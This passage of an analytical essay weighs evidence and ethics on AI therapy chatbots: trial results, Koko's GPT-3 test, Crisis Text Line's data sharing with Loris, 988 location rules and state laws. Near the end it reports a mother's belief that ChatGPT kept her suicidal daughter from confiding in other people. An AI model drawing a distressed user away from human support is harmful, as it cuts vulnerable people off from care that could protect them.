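Results for other chatbots are less impressive than Therabot's. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the scripted chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy on the NHS in London, almost exactly the situation its supporters recommend it for. After 12 weeks, depression scores had changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 patients took part and 30 of them dropped out, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools several trials and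 finds a moderate effect on depression but none on anxiety. "Something is better than nothing" may therefore be true of only some chatbots.

### Chatbots against human care

Few trials have compared a chatbot with a human service. The one closest to NEDA's situation is *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 124 parents in Hong Kong to one or the other. Depression and anxiety scores fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Chen and colleagues call the two services comparable, which is too generous, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference and all 21 people who dropped out came from the nurse group. Most of the parents also had few symptoms to begin with. They filled in the second questionnaire right after the conversation, but its depression questions cover the previous two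 weeks, which the conversation could not have changed.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, ran a much larger trial with 977 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, each student had a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waitlist. On both scales, higher scores mean worse symptoms, and 10 is the usual clinical threshold.

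| Group | Anxiety, before and after | Depression, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 to 6.31 | 7.64 to 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 to 8.65 | 8.15 to 7.88 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 to 8.66 | 7.91 to 8.90 |

Kai beat group therapy on anxiety by about two points, and a smaller advantage remained three months later. On depression, the difference was not significant by the researchers' own test. The anxiety result is evidence against the assumption that a person always helps more. But over half of Kai's advantage came from students in group therapy getting worse, by about as much as those who were waiting, so the human care it outperformed did no better for anxiety than no care. The same team's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports nearly identical results for 995 students and probably describes the same trial, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

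Kai also had licensed clinicians, who reviewed signs of acute distress flagged by software and could respond. Heinz told VTDigger that Therabot could guide a patient through exercises between sessions with a human therapist.

These results make it hard to argue that people without a therapist are always worse off with a chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of closing a helpline. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and the parents in Hong Kong were mostly well, whereas the contacts that overwhelmed NEDA increasingly came from people in crisis. NEDA told those people to call 988, the national crisis line staffed by trained counsellors, rather than leaving them to Tessa.

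## Which rules should govern automated therapy

Unlike the licensed clinicians who watched over Kai's users, a company that sells a chatbot usually isn't bound by a professional code. Zeavin's main argument about regulation, which she made to Bender and Hanna in June 2023, is that companies automating mental health care tend to apply "only data ethics" and drop the ethics of psychiatry and psychology. She called this a "choosing of the lower standard".

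Data ethics covers how a company collects, stores and shares information, for example whether it removes names before passing messages on. Clinical ethics covers what a practitioner owes the person seeking help, such as informed consent and some reason to think the treatment is safe. A company could protect its users' data and still test an unproven treatment on them. Hanna thought even the data standard was weak, because it stops a company from naming people but not from training other products on what they said.

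Zeavin described a related loophole in 2021, writing that an app "may be called a mental health intervention without being designated a therapy", and so escape oversight. Some companies now use the word "therapy" and still escape oversight. In March 2026, KFF Health News found some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store, often with small print stating that they could not diagnose or treat disease. The privacy policy for one of them, OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, said it was no substitute for professional healthcare. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association explained that "therapy is not a legally protected term", so anybody can claim to provide it.

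### Koko's experiment

Koko is an online service whose users ask one another for emotional support. In October 2022 it let users draft their replies with GPT-3, an LLM made by OpenAI, and then edit, send or reject the drafts. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test involved about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that users had rated messages written with GPT-3's help above those written by people alone. He added that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived the people it was helping.

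Zeavin told Bender and Hanna that Koko had "flipped out its volunteer for a ChatGPT without telling users". Bender corrected two of the errors in this claim during the recording. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, and a person still decided whether to send each message. But Bender believed that only the people writing the replies had known about GPT-3.

Morris says the recipients knew too. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up, and that AI-assisted replies were labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". This is his own account, and Gizmodo still had doubts about how well Koko had informed its users. But his claim about the label is specific, and nothing Zeavin or Bender said on the podcast contradicts it.

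Zeavin's larger argument still holds after the correction. A label on a finished message tells recipients what Koko has done, but it doesn't give them a chance to consent beforehand. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that Morris said their knowledge and consent were unnecessary because they had signed the standard user agreement. No ethics board reviewed the experiment, and none was required to, because Koko was a private company working outside formal medicine. Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile", which doesn't show whether they were safe.

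### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, saw that companies might pay for training in difficult conversations, and the board let her start a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai, to provide it. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, later described the terms in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). By boyd's account, the charity kept a significant share of Loris and the right to a seat on its board. Loris received controlled access to messages with identifying details removed, and could use them only to build models for its training. The charity hoped that dividends or a sale of its stake would fund its crisis work.

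Zeavin said on the podcast that the charity "sold the anonymized data" to help build customer service bots for Uber and Lyft. "Sold" is inexact, since boyd says the board refused all offers to buy its data. But the charity owned part of Loris, the company using the data, and would have profited if the data proved valuable. Loris advertised that it drew on nearly 200 million messages. "Bots" is also doubtful, because BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* describes software that helped human agents judge a customer's mood.

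After Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, Crisis Text Line defended itself entirely in terms of data ethics. In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, the charity said it did not "sell or share personally identifiable data with any company". The Electronic Privacy Information Center had supported the charity's earlier work on sharing data with academics, but EPIC (2022) said that commercial use crossed an ethical line however thoroughly the messages were anonymized. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* called the charity's focus on data a distraction. It described a hypothetical text from the charity telling people that their conversation would help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool, after which few people would keep texting.

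Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement on 31 January. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said that it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Hanna recalled that Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, had written to demand an end to the sharing and had urged the Federal Trade Commission to act. The charity itself decided to stop, and Carr's letter was not a rule, although Zeavin said the affair "immediately resulted in policy decisions".

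The charity had sent a link to its terms in an automatic reply to every first text and counted this as consent, but boyd disagreed. "A ToS [terms of service] is not consent," she wrote, and she said she would not vote for Loris again. This episode is the best evidence for Zeavin's argument, because the board included a specialist in the ethics of technology, who worried that texters could be re-identified and wrote contracts to prevent it. The board still approved a use that many texters would have refused.

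But boyd also defends some uses of data without explicit consent. The charity studied old conversations to train its counsellors, and she thought it would have been unethical not to. It also analysed incoming texts so that those at most physical risk would get an answer first. Zeavin finds this sort of analysis "highly reductive" and cites a claimed 99 per cent match between the terms "mg" and "rubber band" and substance abuse. boyd admits that the signals can be biased, but when there are too few counsellors somebody has to wait. These uses differ from Loris mainly in who benefits, since better training helps the next person in crisis and customer service software helps a company's clients.

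### Why a bot seems more anonymous

Zeavin sees a progression in how services have hidden people from their helpers. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous know one another's faces and first names. A hotline volunteer hears only a voice. Chatbot users have no human listener, so they feel they can say anything. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shares more secrets with chatbots than he would with his therapist because he doesn't care how the chatbots perceive him.

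A conversation with a therapy chatbot leaves a record, often linked to an account or a device. Removing names may not protect users for long, because someone could later match the remaining details with other data. In her 2021 essay, Zeavin wrote that "deidentification and anonymity are not static states". KFF Health News found several apps whose App Store pages listed them as not tracking users or sharing their data with advertisers, although their privacy policies described both practices. One founder said an investor had advised him not to rule out advertising because the data was the most valuable thing about such an app.

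Zeavin goes too far in saying that a bot "de-anonymizes all of the data". The danger comes from keeping a record of the conversation, whether a person or a bot is responding. Crisis Text Line kept its texters' messages even though its volunteers were human. A telephone volunteer who takes no notes leaves little for anyone to mine.

### When a crisis line sends the police

If people are identified, the police can also come to their door. Zeavin distinguished between prevention and intervention when she spoke to Mangan in 2022. A hotline that practises prevention waits for people to call and stays with them whatever happens, while one that practises intervention may send somebody to stop them. She wants hotlines to practise prevention, as the early volunteer lines did.

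The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which adopted the number 988 in 2022, told its centres to use the least invasive intervention possible. It also required an "active rescue" when staff judged that a caller was at imminent risk of suicide and unable or unwilling to act to prevent it. According to the Vera Institute of Justice, this often means sending police without the caller's consent. Mad in America cites a study of four centres in which the share of calls that led to a police visit ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Some centres may receive more dangerous calls, but a seventeenfold difference suggests that the chance of a police visit also depends on who answers the call.

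Zeavin told Mangan that many studies show that police intervention and forced hospitalisation increase suicidality. That is hard to establish, because the people police take to hospital are usually at higher risk already. The evidence that police visits deter people from seeking help is more direct. Mad in America describes a survey in which callers said they felt betrayed when police arrived against their explicit wishes, and one said they would never call any hotline again. It also reports that people with experience of mental health crises warned the Lifeline that the mere possibility of call tracing "can deter people from getting Lifeline help", though none of this evidence shows how many people stay away.

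boyd supports contacting emergency services without consent when somebody's life is in immediate danger. She also says that responders don't necessarily tell Crisis Text Line whether the person survived. A line can therefore send help for years without learning how often it saves a life, which makes her position as hard to test as Zeavin's.

### Does 988 know where callers live?

Zeavin said in June 2023 that 988 used data to locate callers "down to their address level". Official documents contradict her. In April 2024 the FCC, which regulates US telephone networks, stated that 988 still chose a crisis centre by the caller's area code and exchange. A caller who had moved from California to Ohio and kept their mobile number would have reached a centre in California.

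The FCC has since changed this with a rule, published in November 2024, that requires mobile carriers to supply a rough location so that 988 can connect callers to a nearby centre. The FCC says carriers must make the location too imprecise to reveal even which cell site received the call. Nationwide carriers had 30 days to comply and smaller ones 24 months. The commission adopted a similar rule for texts in July 2025, with deadlines that run into 2027 for nationwide carriers and 2028 for the rest.

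The FCC calls this georouting and distinguishes it from geolocation, which would transmit a precise location such as a street address. According to Communications Daily's *988 Georouting NPRM Adopted* (2024), Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chair at the time, treated geolocation as a separate question on which the commission would follow mental health experts. 988 now receives better location data than it did when Zeavin spoke, but these rules don't give it an address.

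Zeavin may have been thinking of call tracing, or of proposals to trace calls automatically. The Markup reports that Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, opposed those proposals. Whether 988 already has a caller's address or someone has to trace it matters to a person deciding whether to call, though it will hardly matter to a caller who finds police at the door. If fear of being located keeps people from seeking help, as Zeavin believes, then overstating what information 988 has about callers could also deter them.

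### Sophie Rottenberg and the case for an alert

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how ill she was. Her friend later found the conversation, nearly 1,800 pages long, on Rottenberg's laptop.

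ChatGPT had suggested that Rottenberg contact 988, but nobody knows whether she did. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, and is campaigning for the industry to change. After such deaths, many people want chatbots to alert somebody.

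Zeavin's warning about crisis lines also applies to this demand, though she does not make the comparison. A chatbot can connect people to help by displaying a number or offering to transfer them to a counsellor, and neither conflicts with her view. Alerting a relative or the police without the user's permission would. Yet such an alert may be the only way to reach someone who ignores the number and declines the transfer.

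Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved Rottenberg's life, or whether the prospect of one would have led her to tell the chatbot as little as she told her therapist, who could have acted on what she said. The number of users at risk also makes alerts difficult. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which NPR calculates as more than 1.35 million people. If the company sent an alert for one in a hundred of them, somebody would have to respond to about 13,500 alerts a week.

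Zeavin wants companies to meet the higher standard of clinical ethics, but that standard includes the forced interventions she opposes. boyd writes that many of Crisis Text Line's staff and volunteers have a legal duty to report danger, and that its clinical team taught her "when consent undermines ethical action". Requiring a professional licence would also be awkward for Zeavin, because the hotline volunteers she admires never had one. Her position is coherent if companies must take on a clinician's duties of consent, confidentiality and proof without the power to override a patient, but she has not said this explicitly.

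### What the law covers

Zeavin does not appear to have endorsed any specific law or bill on chatbots since 2023. On the podcast, she recommended a list of support services for people worried about police intervention, which she had helped to publish in Slate. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) makes recommendations on consent, police and location tracking. It thanks her by name, but she may not support every recommendation.

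US states began to regulate AI therapy apps in 2025 because there was no strong federal law, according to Fortune (2025). KFF Health News reports that Nevada, Illinois and California have banned apps from describing their chatbots as therapists. These bans address the complaint that companies name a product as if it were therapy, then deny it in the small print. But where a law controls only the name, a company can call the same product a wellness app, which is the loophole Zeavin described in 2021.

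Utah's law comes closer to addressing Zeavin's concerns about data. Companies there must tell users that they are talking to a machine and may not sell or pass on their health details or messages, according to Quartz (2026). Fines reach $2,500 a violation, and courts can impose up to $5,000. The law would fill part of a federal gap, because patient privacy protections don't cover these apps, Wright told KFF Health News. Whether it would stop another case like Loris probably depends on whether messages without names still count as a user's messages. Koko's label might well have satisfied the disclosure rule. Utah also protects a company from the charge of practising therapy without a licence if the company files a thorough safety policy with the state. Zeavin would recognise most of these rules as data ethics.

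New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since 5 November 2025, requires them to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to crisis help. This is part of what Wilcox asks for, and it is consistent with Zeavin's objection to force as long as the chatbot only makes a referral. But the referral may well be to 988, which can send the police.

At the federal level, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. The inquiry can expose practices but doesn't forbid them. The FTC asked companies including Snap and X.AI how they make money from users' engagement, test for harm and handle data. The question about engagement is close to Zeavin's worry about apps designed to bring people back, which she raises in her account of auto-intimacy.

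Zeavin complained in 2021 that automated care escapes medicine's research standards, a problem the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could do the most to fix. Charlotte Blease, who specialises in trials of digital health products, told KFF Health News that the FDA gives no rigorous advice on how to test them. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department responded that AI-based products must show "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" before being sold in the United States. But the agency's authority depends largely on whether a maker intends its product to diagnose or treat illness, which gives companies a reason to deny that intent in the small print. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a healthcare product, so a rule that covers only apps sold as treatment would not have applied in Harry's case.
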